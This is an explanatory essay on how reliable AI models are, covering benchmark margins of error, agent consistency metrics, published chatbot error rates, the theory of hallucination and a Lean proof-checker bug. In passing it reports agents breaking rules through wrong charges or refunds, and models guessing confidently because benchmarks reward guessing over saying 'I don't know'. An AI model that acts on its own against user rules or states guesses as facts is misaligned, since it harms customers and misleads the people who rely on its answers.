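Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% to 100%. *V*_q is then 1/12 and *V*ₛ is 1/6. For a test with 198 questions, this gives the following 95% margins, in percentage points:

| Runs per question | These 198 questions | All questions like them |
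|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 | ±7.0 |
| 10 | ±1.8 | ±4.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.0 |

Repeating the test can make the first margin as small as the testers like, but the second stays at 4 points or more unless they add new questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test even when it is uncertain which would do better on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues compared simple averages with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In the mixed model's simplest form, the log odds of a right answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. The researchers used simulated data and the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (which tests reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers many languages). NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work, shows that on GPQA-Diamond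 the two methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. That extra precision depends on additional assumptions about how abilities and difficulties behave, so it is only as trustworthy as those assumptions.

Chemistry questions had the highest estimated difficulty for the 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, and the question writers' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted which questions were hard for the models. Testers who choose questions by how hard they look to people may therefore misjudge how hard their test is for AI models.

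None of these intervals shows that the test questions resemble a buyer's work. If the test makers kept only questions that models often get wrong, the intervals estimate the error rate on other hard questions picked in the same way.

### Equal averages, different failures

A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with questions about whether arguments are logically valid. NIST reports that the models were more consistent when they repeated a table question than when they repeated a logic question. However, their success varied more between different table questions than between different logic questions. The 83% average does not show these differences.

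The difference is clearest in two imaginary systems that are both 80% accurate. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. The other solves every task 80% of the time. If each system attempts every task five times, they produce these results:

| Share of tasks | Always solves the same 80% | Solves each task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
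| Right in at least three of five | 80% | 94% |
| Right in at least one of five | 80% | almost 100% |

The 33% is 0.8⁵, the chance of five successes in a row. For a company that handles refund requests, the first system is easier to manage, because staff can learn which requests it gets wrong and handle those themselves. The second system may give different decisions to two customers with the same claim. However, its mistakes are easier to correct when repeating a task does no harm. Running it five times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to 94%, but would not improve the first system's accuracy. The company would need to take the majority answer before paying any refund.

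A single run isn't enough to tell these systems apart, so Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its guide to benchmark testing. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The comment came from researchers who have studied repeated runs of AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions to complete a task. To measure how repeatable the results are, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate the share of successful runs *p̂* for each task and average the following quantity over all tasks:

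outcome consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds exactly half the time scores 0. The first imaginary system scores 1. The second would score 0.36 over a very large number of runs, but about 0.49 on average over five runs, because a few runs can agree by chance. Even an agent that decided every task by coin toss would average 0.2 over five runs. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that this formula corrects an error in the preprint, which gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes. The preprint's consistency scores therefore aren't comparable with the current ones.

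### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and they divide the four into twelve measures:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost similar amounts of time and money.
- *Robustness* compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or users phrase the same request differently.
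- *Predictability* covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for tasks it gets right, along with a combined measure of both.
- *Safety* covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent answers customers and changes bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 original tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the others. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded every task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. An AI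 judge looked for rule violations.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

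The tracker lists all 15 agents, with results averaged over both benchmarks. These are five of them:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

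Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales aren't comparable, and the narrower range for reliability doesn't by itself mean that reliability is improving slowly. The more accurate agents are generally also more reliable by this measure, with a correlation of about 0.91 between accuracy and overall reliability in these figures.

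Whether reliability appears to lag behind accuracy can depend on how improvement is measured. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81. For the later model, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.89. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by only 0.08, but the gap to a perfect score shrank by similar proportions, 48% for accuracy and 42% for reliability.

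The choice of measures also affects the result. Robustness is 0.92 or higher for 12 of the 15 agents, so it adds nearly the same amount to most overall scores and makes them look flat. Without it, overall scores would range from about 0.58 to 0.83, instead of 0.69 to 0.87. Predictability has the opposite effect because it partly measures accuracy again. If an agent always reported 100% confidence, its predictability score would equal its accuracy.

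An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing every time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent in Princeton University's *Benchmark* results solves 12.9% of the tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the agent that solves 79.2%. This is partly because the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² can't be lower than (2 × accuracy − 1)², so an agent with 12.9% accuracy must score at least 0.55, while one with 50% accuracy could score zero. Robustness can also be high for weak agents, since it compares an agent only with its own normal performance. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a robustness of 0.98 for a model that solves about a fifth of the tasks.

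These examples show that the measures Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of raw accuracy are not fully independent of it. But the researchers have a good answer to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable: a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. On the tracker, for example, the agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8% differ by 0.07 in overall reliability, more than a third of the whole range. The one with the higher overall score is more robust and more predictable, but its outcomes are much *less* consistent. A company that needs equal treatment for equal cases might well choose the other one.

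No set of weights will suit every buyer. An auditor may want an agent to take the same steps each time, while someone looking for new ideas would find that a nuisance. An inconsistent agent can still be useful when a person reviews every output, but if its actions take effect immediately, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be unacceptable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may change the weights or leave measures out. They also say that their scores don't measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions, so an overall score of 0.87 doesn't mean that an agent works 87% of the time.

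The study's figures have wide intervals too. GPT-5.5's 79.5% accuracy on τ-bench has a margin of error of about 13 points if the 26 tasks, rather than the 130 runs, count as independent. Its 19-point lead over GPT-5.2 has a margin of about 21 points if the two models' results are treated as separate tests, though a task-by-task comparison would probably narrow that. The researchers connected the models to their tools in only one way for each benchmark. They also set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could, which may make the models look more consistent than they are in normal use. Agents could reach the GAIA answers through a stored file or copies on the web until the researchers closed these routes for the final version.

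There is strong evidence that an accuracy score doesn't measure how repeatable the results are. A single number can't settle whether reliability in general is improving more slowly than accuracy, because the answer depends too much on the scales and weights used. Individual measures of reliability are more useful, though they also depend on the task. In Princeton University's *Agent* profile of GPT-5.5, overall consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA.

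### Repeating the questions over weeks

Five runs in quick succession can't show how a system changes over time. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff checked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff judged the answers on five criteria, including whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

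Many answers were accurate, but Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The results show that a correct answer one day doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the same question the next, but with 22 questions and no overall rate, they don't show how often answers change in general.

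Such changes can have causes that an ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover. A company may update its model or its hidden instructions, and a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages. Sometimes the correct answer changes because the law has changed, so a checker has to update the reference answers too. A chatbot that is wrong on one day in ten will pass a single check 90% of the time. If the days were independent, a checker would need 29 correct daily answers in a row to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. The checker would probably need more, because a chatbot that relies on an outdated page may repeat the same mistake for days.

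## Does a test result hold in real use?

A chatbot can have one error rate on a test and another in daily use even if it never changes, because users ask different questions from the ones in the test. An overall error rate is an average of the rates for each kind of question, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall error rate = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

A tool's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each kind of question, weighted by that kind's share of all questions. Suppose a customer-service tool gets 2% of routine questions and 15% of hard ones wrong. On a test where 80% of the questions are hard, its error rate is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 2% = 12.4%. If 90% of customers' questions are routine, its error rate in use is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%.

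The mix can also change which of two tools is better:

| | Routine questions | Hard questions | Test (80% hard) | In use (90% routine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 2% | 15% | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| Tool B | 4% | 8% | 7.2% | 4.4% |

Tool B has the lower error rate on the test, but tool A makes fewer mistakes with customers. A buyer can reweight the test results to match its own mix of questions if the testers publish an error rate for each kind of question and the buyer knows its mix, for example from sorting a few hundred logged questions. The test's hard questions also have to be about as hard as the buyer's. A buyer who doesn't know the mix can still say that tool A's error rate will be between 2% and 15%, unless customers ask a kind of question that the test left out.

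### Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 the New York Times published an error rate for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results. The AI startup Oumi ran the test at the newspaper's request, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. It tested AI Overviews in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Google replied that the test questions were nothing like real searches.

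Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the method. A program entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the passages the overview cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

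Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to the Times article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Over the same period, the share of correct overviews containing something the sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (63% of 85%) to 39%. One incorrect overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him.

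"Correct" refers only to the question asked, so a correct overview could still contain a false remark about something else. An unsupported claim may also be true. HallOumi++ compared claims with the passages that Google had marked as its sources, and Oumi accepts that Google's model may have used other text from the same pages. The 56% may therefore overstate how often a reader who opened the links would find no support. One unsupported claim is also enough to fail an overview, so longer overviews have more chances to fail. Oumi left out overviews whose cited passages it couldn't locate, so the results don't cover all 4,326 searches.

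Both judges were AI models, and the human check on them was small. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives. One mistake in 25 would be 4%, so Oumi presumably counted individual claims. If the overview is the unit, zero mistakes in 25 is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%. Even if the judge wrongly flagged 11% of the fully supported overviews and made no other mistakes, about 50% of correct overviews would still contain an unsupported claim, instead of 56%. Oumi also had a person check the model that judged correctness, but gives no error rate for that model.

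The most widely repeated claim was that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search shows an overview, which is untrue. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of them do and gets 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. Both calculations also assume that overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on SimpleQA. If half of searches showed an overview and the real error rate were 3.3%, as in the invented example above, the total would be about 9 million an hour, which is still a lot. Nobody has measured either the share of searches that show an overview or the error rate on real searches.

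Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that one AI model was grading another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version, and that everyone in the field, including Google, uses AI judges. Neither reply addresses the objection about real searches, but Google's corrected version wouldn't either, because its questions are selected from SimpleQA.

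Oumi has the stronger argument about wrong reference answers. If about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, the true error rate could be from about 6% to 12%, so "roughly nine in ten" would still be a fair description of the accuracy. The faults also affect both rounds in much the same way, so they can't easily explain a six-point improvement.

The error rate on real searches could be lower or higher than 9%. Google is right that the test questions are unusual. Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, notes that each one had to cause an older OpenAI model to make something up, and quotes the computer scientist Maarten Sap, who calls Google's point "somewhat valid". But overviews may not do better on ordinary searches, because the questions were hard for models working from memory, and Google's system can look things up. Real searches can also be vague or concern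 yesterday's news, unlike SimpleQA's questions. The Times article opens with a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an overview that denied the death, above a news story about it.

Google also objected that the British consumer group Which? appeared to use just 15 queries in its test of money questions. Oumi's set is large enough, but that doesn't make its questions typical. Outsiders could fix this by checking the answers from a random sample of real searches that showed an overview, but Google would have to provide the searches. Until it does, Oumi's study is good evidence that overviews improved on short factual questions and that their citations often don't cover everything in them, but it doesn't establish how many wrong answers Google's users receive.

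### Why published failure rates differ so much

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, used questions that people do ask. The organisers drew its 30 core questions from audience searches, without regard to difficulty. For the study, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue, meaning one that materially affected the answer, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for missing context. An answer could therefore count towards the 45% even if every fact in it was right.

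The 45% is a weighted average too. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, and the other three assistants averaged about 34%. The EBU gave the four nearly equal weight, although some have far more users than others. The error rate also varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup and 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Someone who mostly looks up stable facts would have far fewer problems than someone following a fast-moving story. Unlike in normal use, each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

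Saturn, a British firm that sells AI software to financial advisers, tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 57%. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) explains that Saturn ran each question five times and passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under this rule, a model that gets each required item right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 60% of the time on answers that need ten items.

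Calling many of these failures "wrong" is therefore misleading, because at least 55% of them, or roughly 32% of all answers, were omissions. Invented rules and outdated guidance together made up 8.4% of failures, or about 5% of all answers. An omitted tax deadline can still cost someone as much as a false one. The models failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions and 88% on the hardest, so a person who asked only easy questions would still often get an answer that Saturn would fail.

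Results for election questions separate incomplete answers from false ones more clearly. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states to six AI models in June 2026. It found that 29% of the English answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, but only 12% were outdated or inaccurate. The institute counted an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

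The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and warn against treating the results as typical of the whole country. Even among these states, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio. The researchers also ran each prompt only once and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces rather than the apps that voters use.

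The wording of test questions can make an AI look more reliable than it is in real use. Utah asks mail voters for four digits from an identity document, but officials will still count a ballot without the digits if they can verify the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about the digits, 10 of 12 AI answers mentioned the signature check. A voter who has never heard of the rule can only ask broader questions about voting by mail. In 36 answers to such questions, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

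Two other election studies show how much an error rate depends on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI test in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* reports two rounds of checks on ChatGPT and Google's AI answers. In late 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors. In early 2026, none did. However, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left someone out.

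The 0% also includes responses that were closer to abstentions than to correct answers, because they contained almost nothing that could be wrong. During the second round, Google began answering many election queries with only a list of links. All 79 responses that the researchers collected through one account were such lists.

In most of these studies, a broad count and a narrower count of the same answers give very different rates:

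| Study | Broad count of failures | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, Gemini 3 | 61% not both correct and fully supported | 9% not correct |
| EBU and BBC | 45% with a significant issue | 20% with a significant accuracy issue |
| Saturn | 57% missing or misstating something required | about 5% with an invented rule or outdated guidance |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, English | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
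| Forum AI, elections | 90% failing on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% with a factual error |

Neither column can be used to rank subjects or products, because the questions, models and graders all differed. Which column a reader should use depends on what they will do with the answer. An incomplete answer does little harm if they go on to check the official website, but may do a lot if they don't. Definitions also get lost when people repeat the numbers. For example, States United cites Oumi's 37% and 56% as "error rates", although they are shares of the *correct* answers.

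### Compared with what?

None of these failure rates shows whether people would be better off without the chatbot. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* makes this criticism of Oumi's test, which didn't measure how often people find the right answer using ordinary search results.

A human baseline fills this gap. Testers give people the same questions and mark their answers by the same rules, ideally without knowing which answers came from a person. If financial advisers took Saturn's test and failed half the questions, 57% would look unremarkable and the marking rule would probably be stricter than the job requires. If they failed 5%, the models would be far below professional standard. The people tested should be typical of those who do the work and have their usual time and reference books, because leading experts would set a standard that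 few clients get.

The trainer who answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions for OpenAI provides a rough human baseline, since the AI judge accepted 94.4% of those answers. That is only about three points above the 91% for AI Overviews. Different judges and samples could account for some or all of the gap. The comparison also slightly favours people, because OpenAI had kept only questions on which two earlier trainers agreed.

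The best baseline for a user is whatever that user would otherwise do. For someone who can't afford a financial adviser, this may be a web search or a call to a relative. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) adds that the AI summaries above search results fared worse. With only 30 questions, the comparison is imprecise, but a test of chatbots alone could have led readers back to a worse search engine.

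A chatbot with the same error rate as human advisers could still do more harm. An adviser who misunderstands a pension rule can mislead their own clients, while a popular chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. But if people and the chatbot tend to fail on different questions, a person working with the chatbot could do better than either alone. Testers would also need to measure how the two perform together to find out.

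### When test results go out of date

The EBU's journalists collected their answers in May and June 2025. By the time the report appeared in October, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, with a version of GPT-5. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the report's 45% figure, which described how four products had performed a year earlier.

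Between the BBC's two rounds of testing, six months apart, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell only from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other, that drop has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round but free versions of all four in the second.

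Oumi's figures became outdated even faster, because Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, about a month after Oumi published them. Products can also change during a test. When Google switched to lists of links in February, the average length of some responses in the States United study fell from about 225 words to nine. Google applied the change unevenly and reversed it on some days, so the result depended on the search date.

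Sometimes the facts change while the model stays the same. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania can't reject a mail ballot only because the voter left the date off the envelope or wrote the wrong one. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about mistakes on mail ballots, all six models gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages tested.

A change in tools can matter as much as a change of model. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without the search engine, according to the Miami Herald. The questions may have differed from Oumi's, so the gap between 28% and 9% doesn't show exactly how much search helps. In the election study, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched the web. A company that switches off web search to save money can't rely on test results from before the switch.

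A tool's error rate can change when new users ask different questions, or the same questions in another language. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their voter questions in Spanish, the share of answers that were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate rose from 29% to 45%. In the customer-service example, if the share of hard questions grew from 10% to 30%, tool A's error rate would rise from 3.3% to 5.9% without any change to the tool.

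A type of error can persist in newer models after the measured rates no longer apply. The EBU's journalists found assistants that still named Pope Francis as pope weeks after his death, and a year later newer models were giving voters expired deadlines. Outdated information is therefore worth testing for in the next model too, but its frequency has to be measured again.

A company that uses such a tool can rerun a fixed set of questions after every change and add new ones from its own logs so that the set reflects current use. The set has to be fairly large. With 100 different questions in each round, a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% would be well within the margin of error of nearly 6 points. With 1,000 in each round, the margin would be about 1.8 points, and the company would probably detect the rise.

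## Are computed and curated answers more reliable than learned ones?

Rerunning a set of test questions shows how often a tool fails. Having software calculate the answer can prevent some of those failures. A *computed answer* comes from running a fixed algorithm, often on *curated data*, which people have selected and checked. A *learned answer* comes from a model that has picked up statistical patterns in its training data. WolframAlpha, an online service that Wolfram Research launched in 2009, gives computed answers, while a chatbot with its tools switched off gives learned ones.

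### One question, two systems

Suppose someone asks both systems how densely populated Georgia is. WolframAlpha first turns the words into a formal query, such as "population density of the country Georgia". It then looks up the figures in its database, does any necessary arithmetic, and displays the result below a line headed "Input interpretation". A user who meant the US state can see from that line that the result is for the country.

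A language model instead splits the question into short pieces of text, called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The right number will probably get a high probability if the training data often mentioned Georgia's population density. If the figure rarely appeared there, the model may still produce a number of about the right size, which the user can't tell from a correct one.

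| What can go wrong | WolframAlpha | Language model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| The question | It picks the wrong Georgia, but shows its choice | It picks the wrong Georgia, perhaps without mentioning it |
| The facts | An entry in the database is wrong or out of date | The training data were wrong, out of date or silent, and the model fills the gap with something plausible |
| The arithmetic | The software has a bug | The model predicts a wrong digit |
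| Missing coverage | It returns no answer, or answers a different question | It may answer anyway |

Curated data can mislead even when every entry is right. Official counts of Georgia's population leave out Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which its government doesn't control, but the usual figure for its area includes them. Software that divides that population by that area will understate the country's population density, even though the arithmetic is correct.

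Independent accuracy figures for WolframAlpha are hard to find. Journalists have compared it favourably with chatbots on facts and calculations, but no recent study seems to have graded its answers to a representative sample of questions. The reason to trust it is therefore mostly how it works. A proper test would also have to count the questions it can't answer. Suppose it answered only 40 questions out of 100 and got 39 right, while a chatbot answered 95 and got 88 right. WolframAlpha would have an accuracy of 39% and an error rate of 1%, against 88% and 7% for the chatbot. Someone checking an engineering calculation might prefer WolframAlpha, but most other people would probably prefer the chatbot.

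### Why learned answers go wrong

The model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, though it was told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and other OpenAI researchers, with a colleague at Georgia Tech, use this example in a 2025 paper to argue that such errors follow from the way developers train and grade models.

The argument starts with a base model, which is what a developer has after fitting a model to a huge collection of text but before turning it into a chatbot. The researchers assume, generously, that this text contains no errors. They then consider an easier task than writing: sorting statements into valid and false ones. The statements are an equal mix of valid examples from the text and plausible false ones chosen at random. Any base model can do this sorting if someone sets a threshold and accepts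 every statement to which the model gives a higher probability. Write |*V*| and |*E*| for the numbers of valid and false statements that are plausible, and put the threshold at 1/|*E*|. The researchers prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the chance that the model generates a false statement, and the sorting error is the share of the mixed statements that it misclassifies. The last term, *δ*, measures the model's miscalibration. It is zero if the statements above the threshold make up the same share of the model's output as of real text. This differs from the usual calibration requirement that stated confidence should match accuracy.

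To prove the bound, suppose the model accepts a share *x* of the false statements and rejects a share *y* of the valid text, so its sorting error is (*x* + *y*)/2. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together these make up at least a share *x* of its output. If the model is calibrated, everything at or below that threshold makes up a share *y* of its output. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so at least *y* − |*V*|/|*E*| is false. Adding the two false shares gives at least *x* + *y* − |*V*|/|*E*|, which is the bound.

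If the best available model wrongly judges whether a statement is valid for 15% of statements about a subject, it will generate errors about that subject roughly 30% of the time or more, provided that false statements greatly outnumber valid ones. Spelling has clear patterns, so models distinguish correct from incorrect spellings well and rarely misspell words. Birthdays have no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next one, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one.

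For facts like these, the researchers can say roughly how high the error rate must be. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text had no information about that birthday. New text drawn from the same source should therefore mention birthdays the model has never seen about 20% of the time. A calibrated base model gives dates for such people as often as real text does, and nearly all of them will be wrong. With *N* training examples, the theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

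error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With a million examples and *δ* at zero, the correction terms are large and the 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million it guarantees about 18%. The researchers also show that some calibrated method gets close to this limit, so they aren't just being pessimistic. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version that didn't allow for questions or for "I don't know" as a response.

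The assumption of error-free training text makes the result stronger, since real text contains mistakes that a model can repeat. The most important assumption is calibration, and the researchers give a good reason to expect it in base models. If a model gave its favoured statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would fit the text better, and training usually finds such an easy improvement. Later training can undo this calibration, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

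The bound also doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI's researchers note that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is roughly a small WolframAlpha. The bound doesn't constrain it because it doesn't try to imitate how often people state each kind of fact. A chatbot can avoid the bound in the same way by abstaining, though it then leaves more questions unanswered.

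Some later theoretical results are even worse for systems that must keep producing something new. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), an algorithm sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and has to generate others. For some families of sets, every algorithm has at least one case where it never generates a correct string. But an adversary chooses both the set and the order of the examples, so this result has little bearing on how often a chatbot gets a pension rule wrong.

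Developers could train models to abstain when they are unsure. OpenAI's researchers argue that developers have done this less than they might because tests that score an abstention the same as a mistake reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score it below an answer containing hallucinations. The researchers propose that each question's instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers, with the penalty for mistakes set to match. For a target of 90%, a mistake would lose nine points.

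This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training one model under each scoring rule and comparing them. The theorem is better supported, and it shows that learned answers deserve the least trust when they concern facts that have no pattern and that few people have written about. Users often can't tell how frequently a fact appeared in the training data, though, and they can't judge this from the fluency of the answer.

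### Bugs in computed answers

Computed answers can be wrong. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong results for certain divisions because a table built into the chip had missing entries. Mathematicians have also published examples of wrong results from computer algebra systems, including Mathematica, the software WolframAlpha runs on.

In July 2026, Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, accepted a false proof, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It exploited a missing check in how Lean's kernel, the relatively small part of the program that decides whether each step follows from the previous ones, handled one kind of definition. A second checker, nanoda, which another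 programmer had written independently, also accepted the proof, but only in a week-old version with a different bug.

Three days after Kumar published the false proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short example and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. They could do this because the fault was exactly reproducible. Anyone could run the example and see the kernel accept it, then install the fix and see the kernel reject it. The developers also added the example to a permanent set of tests so that the same bug can't return unnoticed.

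Nobody can fix a learned error in quite this way. A developer could train DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's correct birthday, but wouldn't learn which other birthdays it gets wrong, and the training could change answers to unrelated questions. To find out how often the model is wrong, someone has to ask it about a sample of people and count the wrong answers.

Randomness is only part of the difference. A developer who turns off a model's randomness may get the same wrong birthday every time and still have no faulty line of code to correct, while some ordinary bugs appear only intermittently. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, mention an Anthropic employee who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of the company's software into formal languages. This led to 16 sets of corrections, some for race conditions, which are faults that appear only when parts of a program run in a certain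 order.

Testing can miss repeatable faults too, if few inputs trigger them. Ruling out a fault that affects one random input in a billion takes about three billion trials without an error. A proof can rule out such faults for all inputs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a new kernel, con-leche, that Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts is consistent, assuming that a standard version of set theory is. This excludes programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but not in the compiler, which translates the kernel into machine instructions, or in the runtime, the supporting code it needs while running. For that reason, Lean also comes with a version of the kernel written in another language, and a false proof would have to get past both.

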